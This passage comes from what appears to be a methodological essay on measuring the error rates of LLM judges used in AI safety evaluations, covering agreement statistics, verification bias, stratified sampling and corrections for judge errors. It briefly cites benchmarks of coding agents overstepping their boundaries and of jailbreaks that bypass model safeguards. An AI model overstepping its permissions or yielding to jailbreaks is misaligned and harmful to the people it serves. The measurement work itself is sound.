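The same doubt applies to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their boundaries. One of its judges, Gemini 3 Flash, has a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 for damage to the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the paradox, since those violations were rare and raw agreement was high. But kappa is negative only when TP × TN is smaller than FP × FN. When true negatives are plentiful and disagreements are few, that practically requires TP to be zero. So the judge probably found none of the rare violations that people had labelled, in which case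 the negative kappas reflect a real failure to detect them.

Some papers report raw agreement alongside kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does so because safety labels are often lopsided. Reporting both helps only if they are calculated on the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

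Most of that gap probably comes from ties, and the rest from chance correction. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues describe the three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement at about one third. With 85% agreement over all the pairs, including ties, kappa would then be about 0.77.

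### Five names for one coefficient

Papers often back up kappa with correlation coefficients. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five of these are identical when both the verdicts and the labels are binary: Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ_b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. All five equal

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

Phi, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, is Pearson's correlation applied to zeros and ones. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's calculated on ranks. When the data have only two possible values, converting them to ranks replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

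Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of items. The judge and the people put a pair in the same order if one item is a true positive and the other a true negative, which gives TP × TN pairs. They put it in opposite orders if one item is a false positive and the other a false negative, which gives FP × FN pairs. The first count minus the second is the numerator of phi, and Kendall's correction for ties gives phi's denominator.

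In the running example, all five coefficients are 0.73. A paper that listed them separately would seem to have five pieces of evidence for its judge when it had only one. The coefficients aren't generally equal for scores from 1 to 5, or when "cannot assess" counts as a third label.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi, up to a factor of two, but a different denominator. It is never further from zero than phi, and a nonzero kappa equals phi only when the judged rate matches the true rate. A gap between them therefore indicates that the judge flags too many or too few items, but the gap can be small even when the judged rate is far off. In the memory study's matrix, the judged rate is 12.9 points too high, yet phi is 0.71 and kappa is 0.67. Comparing the judged and true rates directly is easier and also shows the direction of the error.

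None of these statistics shows the direction of a judge's errors, because swapping the false positives and false negatives leaves them all unchanged. The memory study's judge made 112 false positives and 2 false negatives. If those counts were swapped, agreement would still be 86.7%, kappa 0.67, phi 0.71 and F1 0.75. But the false negative rate would be 39% instead of 1%, and the judged rate would be 12.9 points too low instead of too high. A safety team would want to know which of these judges it had, and could work this out from the four counts in the confusion matrix.

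### How precision depends on prevalence

The running example's judge has a precision of 75% on a chatbot whose true unsafe rate is 18.3%. Suppose the team uses it on a much safer chatbot, with a true unsafe rate of 1%, and the judge's two error rates stay the same. Of 10,000 responses, 100 are unsafe, and the judge flags about 82 of them. It also flags 6.1% of the 9,900 safe responses, or about 606. Only 82 of its 688 flags are right, a precision of 12%.

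In general,

precision = (1 − FNR) × *p* / [(1 − FNR) × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

| True unsafe rate | Judged rate | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 41% | 1.0% |
| 18.3% | 20% | 75% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 44% | 93% | 16% |

A published precision therefore applies only to data with a similar share of unsafe responses. The judged rate is also misleading for very safe chatbots, because with these error rates the judge would label about 6% of responses unsafe on average even if none were.

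Even if the running example's judge caught every unsafe response, its precision at a 1% true rate would rise only from 12% to 14%. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy*, which models rapid HIV tests with the same formula, likewise notes that even perfect sensitivity doesn't guarantee a good predictive value when an infection is rare. At the judge's current sensitivity, restoring precision to 75% would require cutting the false positive rate from 6.1% to about 0.3%.

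All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across datasets. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that they can vary with the population and study design. The assumption looks much less safe for LLM judges. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used the same judge on three datasets and published its precision and error counts for each. Rebuilding the matrices from those figures gives a false positive rate of about 1% on emails from the energy company Enron, 17% on synthetic medical-office messages and 29% on synthetic messages to a university registrar. If the true rate were 1%, the judge's precision would be about 46% with the Enron error rates and 3% with the registrar ones.

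## Inspecting false positives and false negatives

The error rates in the running example come from a random sample of 300 responses. A team with less time might read only the responses that the judge flagged. They could then measure precision, but they couldn't find any false negatives.

### Reading only the flagged responses

Suppose the team reads all 180 flagged responses and finds 135 unsafe. Precision is 135/180, or 75%. The 720 unflagged responses could include no unsafe ones or hundreds. If the team calculated error rates from the flagged responses alone, the false negative rate would be 0% and the false positive rate 100%, no matter how good the judge was.

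Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a biopsy after an abnormal screening result and rarely after a normal one, so they seldom discover the cases that screening missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. If the biopsied patients are representative of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The scan's sensitivity then falls to 57%, and its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

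This correction, from Begg and Greenes, takes the share of sick patients among those verified in each group and applies it to that group's unverified patients. It assumes that the verified patients in each group were chosen at random. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that precision and the false omission rate need no correction under that assumption. For a judge, the assumption fails if reviewers pick unflagged responses to check because they look suspicious.

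Verification bias was once very common in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

A related mistake is to check the two groups by different standards. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray and most of the others had a follow-up phone call. Some patients with a negative result also had an X-ray, and de Groot and colleagues used them to estimate that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% reliability doctors wanted. A team would make the same mistake if experts read the flagged responses while a cheaper model checked the rest.

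### Weighting a sample back to the population

The remedy is to read a random sample of responses from each group and weight the results by group size. Suppose the team samples 100 of the 180 flagged responses and 100 of the 720 unflagged ones. People find 75 unsafe responses in the flagged sample and four in the unflagged sample. Each sampled flagged response represents 180/100 = 1.8 responses, and each sampled unflagged one represents 720/100 = 7.2.

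| | Count in the sample | Weight | Estimate for all 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 75 | 1.8 | 135 |
| False positives | 25 | 1.8 | 45 |
| False negatives | 4 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| True negatives | 96 | 7.2 | 691.2 |

Without the weights, the false negative rate is 4/79, or 5.1%, and the false positive rate is 25/121, or 20.7%. With them, the false negative rate is 28.8/163.8, or 17.6%, and the false positive rate is 45/736.2, or 6.1%. The unweighted rates make the judge look over-sensitive, but its larger problem is missing unsafe responses. Precision is 75% either way because it uses only the flagged group.

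The weighted false negative rate depends heavily on the four misses. With three misses, it would be 14%, and with five, 21%. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 100 is about 1.6% to 9.8%, so the false negative rate could be from about 8% to 34%, before allowing for sampling error in the flagged group.

Even if none of the 100 unflagged responses checked were unsafe, the false negative rate could still be 14%, because by the rule of three, zero out of 100 is compatible with 3% of all unflagged responses being unsafe. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. They calculated that a single false negative would have reduced the figure to 70%.

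An equal split isn't always the best design. A random draw of 200 responses would include about 160 unflagged ones, so it would measure the false negative rate slightly better. The equal split measures precision better, because it includes 100 flagged responses instead of about 40. It also helps a lot when flags are rare, because if the judge flagged only 1% of responses, a random draw of 200 would contain about two flagged ones.

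### A stratified sample in practice

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stratified their sample because some verdicts were rare. They tested how well six models resist attempts to obtain harmful help. The judge, GPT-5.2, sorted responses into five classes: compliance (the response gave the harmful help), partial compliance (the help was incomplete but usable), direct refusal, indirect refusal, and no usable content.

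The researchers chose 170 responses by verdict because a random sample would have been mostly refusals. They took 50 judged compliant, 50 judged partially compliant, 40 from the other three classes, and 30 that had no verdict because a content policy had blocked the judge. The agreement figures cover the 140 responses with verdicts.

People also read the 30 blocked responses and classed 23 as having no usable content and seven as direct refusals. None contained harmful help. By contrast, the Fanar judge's filter mostly blocked misaligned responses.

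The published precision and recall for "compliance" imply 29 true positives, 21 false positives, two false negatives and 88 true negatives. Wang and colleagues re-weighted accuracy and kappa to reflect how often the judge gave each verdict, but their recall of 94% comes from the raw sample. Kappa is close to the F1 score when a class is rare, so the weighted kappa of 0.67 and the precision of 58% imply a weighted recall of about 82%.

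| Full compliance against everything else | Raw sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 58% | 58% |
| False negative rate | 2/31 = 6% | about 18% (implied) |
| False positive rate | 21/109 = 19% | 1% to 2% (implied) |

The implied false negative rate is a rough estimate because it depends on only two misses. Still, weighting changes these error rates much as it does in the running example. A reader who took the 94% recall at face value would probably overestimate how many harmful responses the judge catches.

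### Reading the errors

An error rate doesn't show why a judge errs, so someone has to read the responses. They should label the flagged and unflagged responses in random order before seeing the verdicts, because a reader who knows that the judge flagged a response will look harder for something wrong with it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* gives the same advice for medicine, where the people applying the definitive test should ideally not know the result of the test under study.

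Two people then label each response independently, using the judge's rubric. A third person, who also hasn't seen the judge's verdicts, settles any disagreements. The team should keep the original labels because they show how often the first two people disagreed.

The team also has to decide what the annotators see. In MUSE, they saw what the judge saw, which was one response without the earlier conversation. This fairly tests whether the judge applied the rubric correctly, but neither the judge nor the annotators could spot harm that emerges only across several turns. Showing annotators the whole conversation would reveal such cases.

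Only after the labels are final should the team look at the verdicts, read the judge's explanations and sort the errors by cause. For the 25 false positives in the running example, the result might be:

| Cause | Example | Count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the rubric | The response gives the standard dose of a painkiller, and the rubric has no rule for ordinary medical information | 11 | Add a rule |
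| Missing context | The response translates a threat that the user received and wants to report, but the judge saw only the translation | 6 | Show the judge the conversation |
| Surface cue | The response explains how to "kill" a frozen computer program | 5 | Revise the prompt or change the judge |
| Wrong reference label | The annotators overlooked a dangerous step late in a long answer | 3 | Correct the label |

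Reading some of the correct verdicts is also worthwhile, because a judge can flag an unsafe response for a bad reason and then get the next one wrong.

Four false negatives are too few to reveal a pattern. The team can look for more with keyword searches or a second judge. These extra cases can help the team understand the judge's mistakes, but it should leave them out of the error rates because they aren't a random sample of the unflagged responses.

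Correcting reference labels can also bias the results if the team rereads only the disagreements. Every label it changes will increase agreement, and it will never find the items on which the judge and the annotators made the same mistake. If three of the 25 false positives were really unsafe, for example, correcting their labels would raise precision in the sample from 75% to 78%. Medical researchers call rereading only the disagreements *discrepant resolution*, and the US Food and Drug Administration gives its problems special attention in guidance on diagnostic tests. The team should therefore reread a random sample of the agreements as well.

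### False positives that were real errors

A judge can also appear to be wrong because the reference labels measure something narrower than what the judge was asked to assess. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, studied judges that check answers against source documents. They changed one fact in the documents for each question, had three models answer from the altered versions, and then had the same models judge every answer against the originals. An automatic label recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted error, but the judges were told to flag any factual error.

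By the automatic labels, the judges wrongly flagged 209 of 1,087 verdicts on answers that had avoided the planted error, a false positive rate of 19%. A human reviewer then checked 88 cases from all four cells of the matrix:

| Cell, by automatic label | Reviewed | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 23 | 21 correct, 1 right verdict for the wrong reason, 1 wrong label |
| False positive | 25 | 22 valid detections of another error, 2 wrong labels, 1 unclear |
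| False negative | 9 | 6 real misses, 3 wrong labels |
| True negative | 31 | 31 correct |

None of the 25 apparent false positives was a confirmed false alarm. In one, the planted error concerned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The answer avoided that error but credited the SEC with a lease-accounting rule that the source attributes to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. The judge was right to flag the answer, but the flag counted as a mistake under the automatic label.

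The 19% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these judges raise false alarms, but the review doesn't provide a better one. Selvam and Ghosh chose cases to cover different kinds of answer, so the 25 aren't a random sample of the 209. Even if they were, finding no false alarms among the 25 would be compatible with false alarms in up to 12% of the 209. There was also only one reviewer, who had to decide whether the judge's decision was correct. Knowing that decision may have made the reviewer more inclined to agree with it.

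The running example could have the same problem. If annotators labelled only whether a response gave dangerous instructions, while the judge also looked for harassment, every correct harassment flag would count as a false positive.

### When more than one label is defensible

All of these rates treat the human label as the truth, but careful people using the same rubric can disagree. In MUSE, two annotators judging which responses were full compliance had a kappa of only 0.56. The kappa between the judge and people was 0.61, on a different sample. These figures give no reason to think that a third person would have matched the labels better than the judge did.

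Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and adjudication can fix it. But a careful person may find two labels reasonable because the rubric is vague or the response lacks context. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual practice of making annotators choose one label discards this information. It proposes collecting a *response set* instead, in which annotators mark every label that could reasonably apply.

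Suppose 40% of annotators call a response unsafe when they have to choose one label. Different opinions could produce this result. In one case, 40% are sure the response is unsafe and 60% are sure it is safe. In another, 10% are sure it is unsafe, 30% are sure it is safe, and 60% find both labels reasonable and pick one at random. So 40% consider "unsafe" a reasonable label in the first case, and 70% do in the second. A company that blocks responses when at least half of annotators consider "unsafe" reasonable should block this one only in the second case, but it can't tell the two cases apart from the forced choices.

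Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning it has an option for every combination of reasonable labels. For a yes-or-no question, this would require adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to use it when both answers are reasonable.

They then tested how much this matters for choosing a judge by having nine commercial models rate items in both formats on 11 tasks. The judges differed widely in how they resolved doubtful cases. On one task about summary fluency, for example, the estimated chance that a judge would accept "fluent" as reasonable after choosing "not fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%.

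Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In an earlier version of the toxicity test, which compared eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small matched people's decisions about what to filter most often.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate human response sets. They varied how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, using the range they had measured in the judges, but people's rates may fall outside it. The 31% is the worst case, and on some tasks both methods chose the same judge. The theoretical point and the finding that judges resolve doubtful cases differently from one another don't depend on the simulation.

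Response sets take annotators more effort than forced choices, but a team may not need many. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items and using them to adjust the remaining forced choices worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

False positive and false negative rates still make sense when people disagree, but only together with a rule for contested items. Suppose annotators in the running example find both labels reasonable for 20 of the 100 flagged responses in the sample and six of the 100 unflagged ones. Another 65 flagged and two unflagged responses are clearly unsafe, and the rest are clearly safe. After weighting, the results are:

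| Contested responses count as | True unsafe rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 14.6% | 11% | 8% |
| Whatever people chose when forced | 18.2% | 18% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 23.4% | 27% | 4% |
| Nothing (left out) | 16.0% | 11% | 4% |

The judge's verdicts are the same in every row. Leaving out contested responses gives the lowest error rates of both kinds, so a team that does this should also report that it left out about 9% of the responses. Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the judge choose the rule. A company filtering content for children might count contested responses as unsafe, while a researcher counting clear violations might count them as safe. Publishing the error rates under both rules would serve both readers.

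MUSE does something similar by reporting two attack success rates, one that counts only full compliance and one that also counts partial compliance. For one type of attack on Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 27% and 83%. With a gap that large, the definition of success could easily matter more than the judge's mistakes.

### Keeping test items separate

Once the team has found that 11 false positives came from a gap in the rubric, it will naturally add a rule and run the judge again. Running it on the same 200 responses would exaggerate the improvement, because the team wrote the new rule for those 11 cases. The revised rubric might do no better on responses the team hasn't read.

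Trying many versions of a prompt has the same effect even if nobody reads the errors. Suppose a team tests ten wordings on the same 55 unsafe responses, and each wording would miss 18% in the long run. If their errors were independent, the wording with the fewest misses would appear to miss only 10% or 11% on average. In practice, different wordings tend to fail on the same responses, so the distortion would be smaller. A confidence interval that ignores this selection will also be too narrow. Cronin and Vickers suspected this in a heart disease study that used the same patients to choose its statistical model and calculate its intervals.

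The team should divide the labelled items into two parts before anyone reads the errors. It can read the first part freely, use it to revise the rubric and take examples from it for the judge prompt. It should test the judge on the second part only once, after finalizing the rubric, the judge model and the parser. All responses to the same prompt should go in the same part. Otherwise, the judge would be tested on near-copies of items the team had already studied.

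Splitting the items leaves fewer labels for estimating each published rate. With only four misses in the sample, an even split would put about two in each part. A team on a small budget could instead use all 200 existing labels to improve the judge and collect new ones for the final test. If the final test leads to another change in the rubric, the team will need new labels again to estimate the revised judge's error rates.

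## Correcting a result for the judge's errors

The judge in the running example flagged 20% of the scored responses. It wrongly flags 6.1% of safe responses and misses 18.2% of unsafe ones. A team that knows both error rates can use them to correct the 20% and estimate how many responses people would call unsafe.

### From the judged rate back to the true rate

Let *p* be the true rate and *r* the judged rate. The judge catches a share 1 − FNR of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, so on average

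*r* = (1 − FNR) × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + *J* × *p*

where *J* is Youden's J, here 0.757. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − FPR) / *J*

In the running example, this is (0.200 − 0.061)/0.757, or 18.3%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula for a failure rate, as above, and proposes an alternative that fits all the rates together while constraining the judge's error rates.

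The 18.3% matches the share of unsafe responses in the human-labelled sample (55/300) only because the judge flagged exactly 20% of both the sample and the full set. If the same judge flagged 10% of another chatbot's responses, the corrected rate would be 5.1%. If it flagged 5%, the corrected rate would be −1.5%. A negative rate means either that chance has pushed the judged rate down or that the error rates don't apply to this chatbot. Lee and colleagues' code changes negative results to zero, so a team using it should look at the result before the code changes it.

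The correction covers only the 900 scored responses and implies that 165 of them are unsafe. The unsafe rate for all 1,000 responses is therefore between 16.5%, if none of the 100 unscorable responses are unsafe, and 26.5%, if all of them are. Human labels for half of the unscorable responses suggested that 60 of the 100 are unsafe, which would make the overall rate 22.5%. In this example, the missing verdicts matter more than the judge's errors, since correcting those errors moved the result by only 1.7 points.

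### The margin of error

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine them with the *delta method*, which approximates how small errors in the inputs of a formula affect its output. With unsafe as the positive class, their formula is

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × FNR(1 − FNR)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of verdicts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of responses that people labelled safe and unsafe.

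| Source of uncertainty | Items | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate | 900 verdicts | 42% |
| False positive rate | 245 safe responses | 37% |
| False negative rate | 55 unsafe responses | 21% |

The false negative rate is the least certain of the three, but it contributes least because it affects only the 18% of responses that are unsafe. Dividing by *J*² enlarges all three terms. The corrected result is 18.3% plus or minus 5.3 points, compared with 20% plus or minus 2.6 points for the raw figure. The raw margin is smaller because it leaves out the judge's errors.

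More verdicts would shrink only the first term. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would be about 4.1 points, and only more human labels could reduce it further.

The formula treats the labelled responses and the judged ones as separate samples. Here the 300 are part of the 900, so the 5.3 is approximate and somewhat too large. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing an interval calculated after adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps with small samples. That interval runs from 13.1% to 24.1%.

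### Claims that a judged rate is a bound

Some researchers measure their judge's errors but report the uncorrected results as an upper or lower bound. This is safe only if the judge errs in the same direction at every true rate in the study. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate *p* is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when *p* is above it.

The crossing point can vary widely between judges. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests how well models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Its judge rarely raises a false alarm but misses almost a quarter of successful attacks. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flags more than a third of safe responses, partly because the developers tuned it to avoid misses.

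| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Overstates true rates below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 6.1% | 18.2% | 25% |
| Lin and colleagues' audio study | 13.7% | 1.6% | 89% |
| Said and Sani's Hausa study | 13.3% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Security leaderboard | 2.3% | 23.6% | 9% |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | 37.9% | 16.4% | 70% |

Lin and colleagues call their judged attack rates upper bounds. That is reasonable for nearly any result they could report, because the crossing point is 89%. But the overstatement can't be the same size everywhere. One version of their defence lowered the judged rate for the model Kimi-Audio to 6.8%, half the judge's false positive rate. Correcting that figure would give an impossible rate of −8%, so the judge probably produced fewer false positives on those responses than in the validation sample.

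Said and Sani describe their attack success rates as "conservative lower bounds" because the judge missed 26 violations. Their judge also made false positives, and at about the same rate, so the direction of the bias depends on the subgroup:

| Responses | Judged unsafe | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.8% | 70% |
| Past-tense prompts | 84.4% | 97% |
| Future-tense prompts | 42.8% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa, future tense | 23.3% | 14% |
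| Gemini 3 Pro, English, past tense | 91.7% | 107% |

The overall 64.8% is probably too low, as they say, but the figure for Claude in Hausa is probably too high. The impossible 107% comes from only 60 responses, so chance could explain it. The judge may also miss a smaller share of blatant violations. The crossing point depends on ten false positives and could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that every figure is a lower bound, but not to correct each subgroup's figure with confidence.

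The leaderboard's judge would be easy to mistake for one that always understates, since its false negative rate is ten times its false positive rate. Yet by these figures it overstates the jailbreak rate of any model whose true rate is under about 9%. (The researchers balanced much of their sample by verdict, so this crossing point is rough unless they weighted the results back.)

### How well the correction works

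Lee and colleagues tested the method by simulation. Their simulated judge accepted 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. For each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%, they generated 1,000 verdicts and 200 labelled answers, and repeated this 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. These results confirm the mathematics, but the simulated judge had the same error rates in both samples, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

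Their second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. The researchers then estimated six models' win rates, using a random 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could separate a strong model from a weak one but not two similar ones.

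Since the correction needs human labels, a team could also skip the judge and calculate the unsafe rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the variance of the two estimates when both use the same labels, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a judge that is equally accurate on both classes. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the corrected estimate has lower variance when the true unsafe rate is between 6% and 94%. At 90% accuracy, the range narrows to 17% to 83%. Below about 85%, using the human labels alone always gives lower variance.

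This matters for safety tests, where true rates are often low. Even with a judge that is 90% accurate, a team testing a chatbot with a 5% unsafe rate would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge's verdicts and averaging the human labels.

Lee and colleagues also suggest running a small pilot to decide how many safe and how many unsafe responses to label. For the running example, their rule would give about 90 unsafe and 210 safe responses instead of 55 and 245. The margin would stay at 5.3 points, so finding the extra unsafe responses wouldn't be worth the effort for this purpose.

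### Weak judges

Fiedler (2026) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a corrected figure can be less trustworthy than it looks. One problem is that the correction divides by *J*. If both error rates in the running example were 35%, *J* would be 0.3 and the margin would grow from 5.3 points to about 21. Fiedler also cites Matthias Greiner's 2003 finding in veterinary epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The correction removes bias but adds variance, and with a weak judge or few labels, the added variance can outweigh the benefit of removing the bias.

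*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often language models recommend products or films that aren't in a given catalogue, and corrects those rates for the judge's errors. On Amazon's catalogue, the correction gave usable results and left the order of the catalogues unchanged. On the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's two error rates came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

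Impossible results can also come from putting the wrong quantity into the formula. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to judges that compare pairs of responses, and 30 of 35 corrected values came out above 100%. The paper used the judge's accuracy where the formula requires the share of items that received a particular verdict. For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, that calculation always returns exactly 100%, and it returns more than 100% for any category on which the judge does better than its average. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the correction performs when a team uses it as intended.

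### Borrowed error rates

Fiedler's other objection concerns a tempting shortcut. A team measures the judge's error rates on one chatbot and reuses them for the next, which saves a new round of labelling. This is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots. If it doesn't, the bias in the second chatbot's corrected rate is

bias = [(1 − *p*) × (difference in FPR) − *p* × (difference in FNR)] / *J*

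Suppose a second chatbot has the same true unsafe rate of 18.3%, but its longer answers lead the judge to flag 10% of its safe responses instead of 6.1%. The raw rates would differ by 3.2 points although the chatbots are equally safe. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot would increase the false difference to 4.2 points.

In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was five points and *J* was 0.3 for the first model. When *J* was 0.6 for the second, the correction with shared error rates was more biased than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

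Fiedler then tried the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose correct answers are known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on a third of the questions and estimated accuracy on the rest. For the shared correction, he used the error rates from Qwen 2.5 7B for both models. The differences below are Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

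| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

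In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but the raw comparison showed it well behind, and the shared correction showed it much further behind. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction gave a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points, which would have made a reader confident that Qwen was better. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this false confidence but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points.

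A comparison can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the two models at 72% and 70% accuracy, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them was almost exactly correct.

Unusually, these judges couldn't see the final answer, yet the reference label was whether that answer was right. A judge that rejected a response for thin reasoning was therefore marked wrong if the answer was correct. Their *J* values are probably lower than those of judges that see the whole response, so the study shows how badly a shared correction can fail but doesn't establish how often that happens.

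Fiedler proposes publishing *J* for each evaluated model and the difference between the two values, each with a confidence interval. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, that is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both models. Sharing error rates can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In maths, it included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still found a clear difference between two models that were practically tied.

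### Whether error rates carry over

Other evidence on how much error rates vary between models is mixed. In the recommender study, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models under test, yet its net error was −4.1 points on that model's recommendations and −3.9 on the others'. But the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have hidden some errors. Said and Sani had GPT-4o recheck 150 of their Gemini judge's verdicts. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's responses safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe. If the 150 were evenly divided among three models, that gap is four responses.

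On the security leaderboard, the judge's false negative rate was similar for the two models most vulnerable to attack, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. It varied much more by subject, from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. If a model's true jailbreak rate were 40% in both subjects, a correction using the judge's overall error rates would give about 47% for cyberattacks and 35% for biology.

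*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same point about attack methods. Some jailbreaks add nonsense strings to a prompt, which may confuse the model into producing a hallucinated reply that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. Such an attack would look more successful than it was, even though the same judge graded every attack.

This matters for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, whose developers warn against reading its unsafe rates as precise estimates but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to a fixed reference. Comparing with a reference removes only the errors that affect all systems equally, and the judge's high false positive rate leaves a lot of room for errors that differ between systems. If the judge flagged 35% of one system's safe responses and 41% of another's, two systems with a true unsafe rate of 10% would have measured rates more than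 five points apart. Publishing the judge's error rates for each system would show whether this happens.

### Prediction-powered inference

If a team has human labels for the chatbot it is evaluating, it can correct the judged rate without using the two error rates. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the verdicts:

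estimated rate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (judged rate on unlabelled items − judged rate on labelled items)

If the judge flags more of the unlabelled responses than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too few unsafe responses by chance, so the formula raises the estimate. The number λ sets how far. The running example has 300 labelled and 600 unlabelled responses, and every choice of λ gives 18.3% because the judge flagged 20% of both. The margins of error differ:

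| Method | λ | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 4.4 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.47 | 3.5 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 4.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/*J* = 1.32 | 5.9 points |

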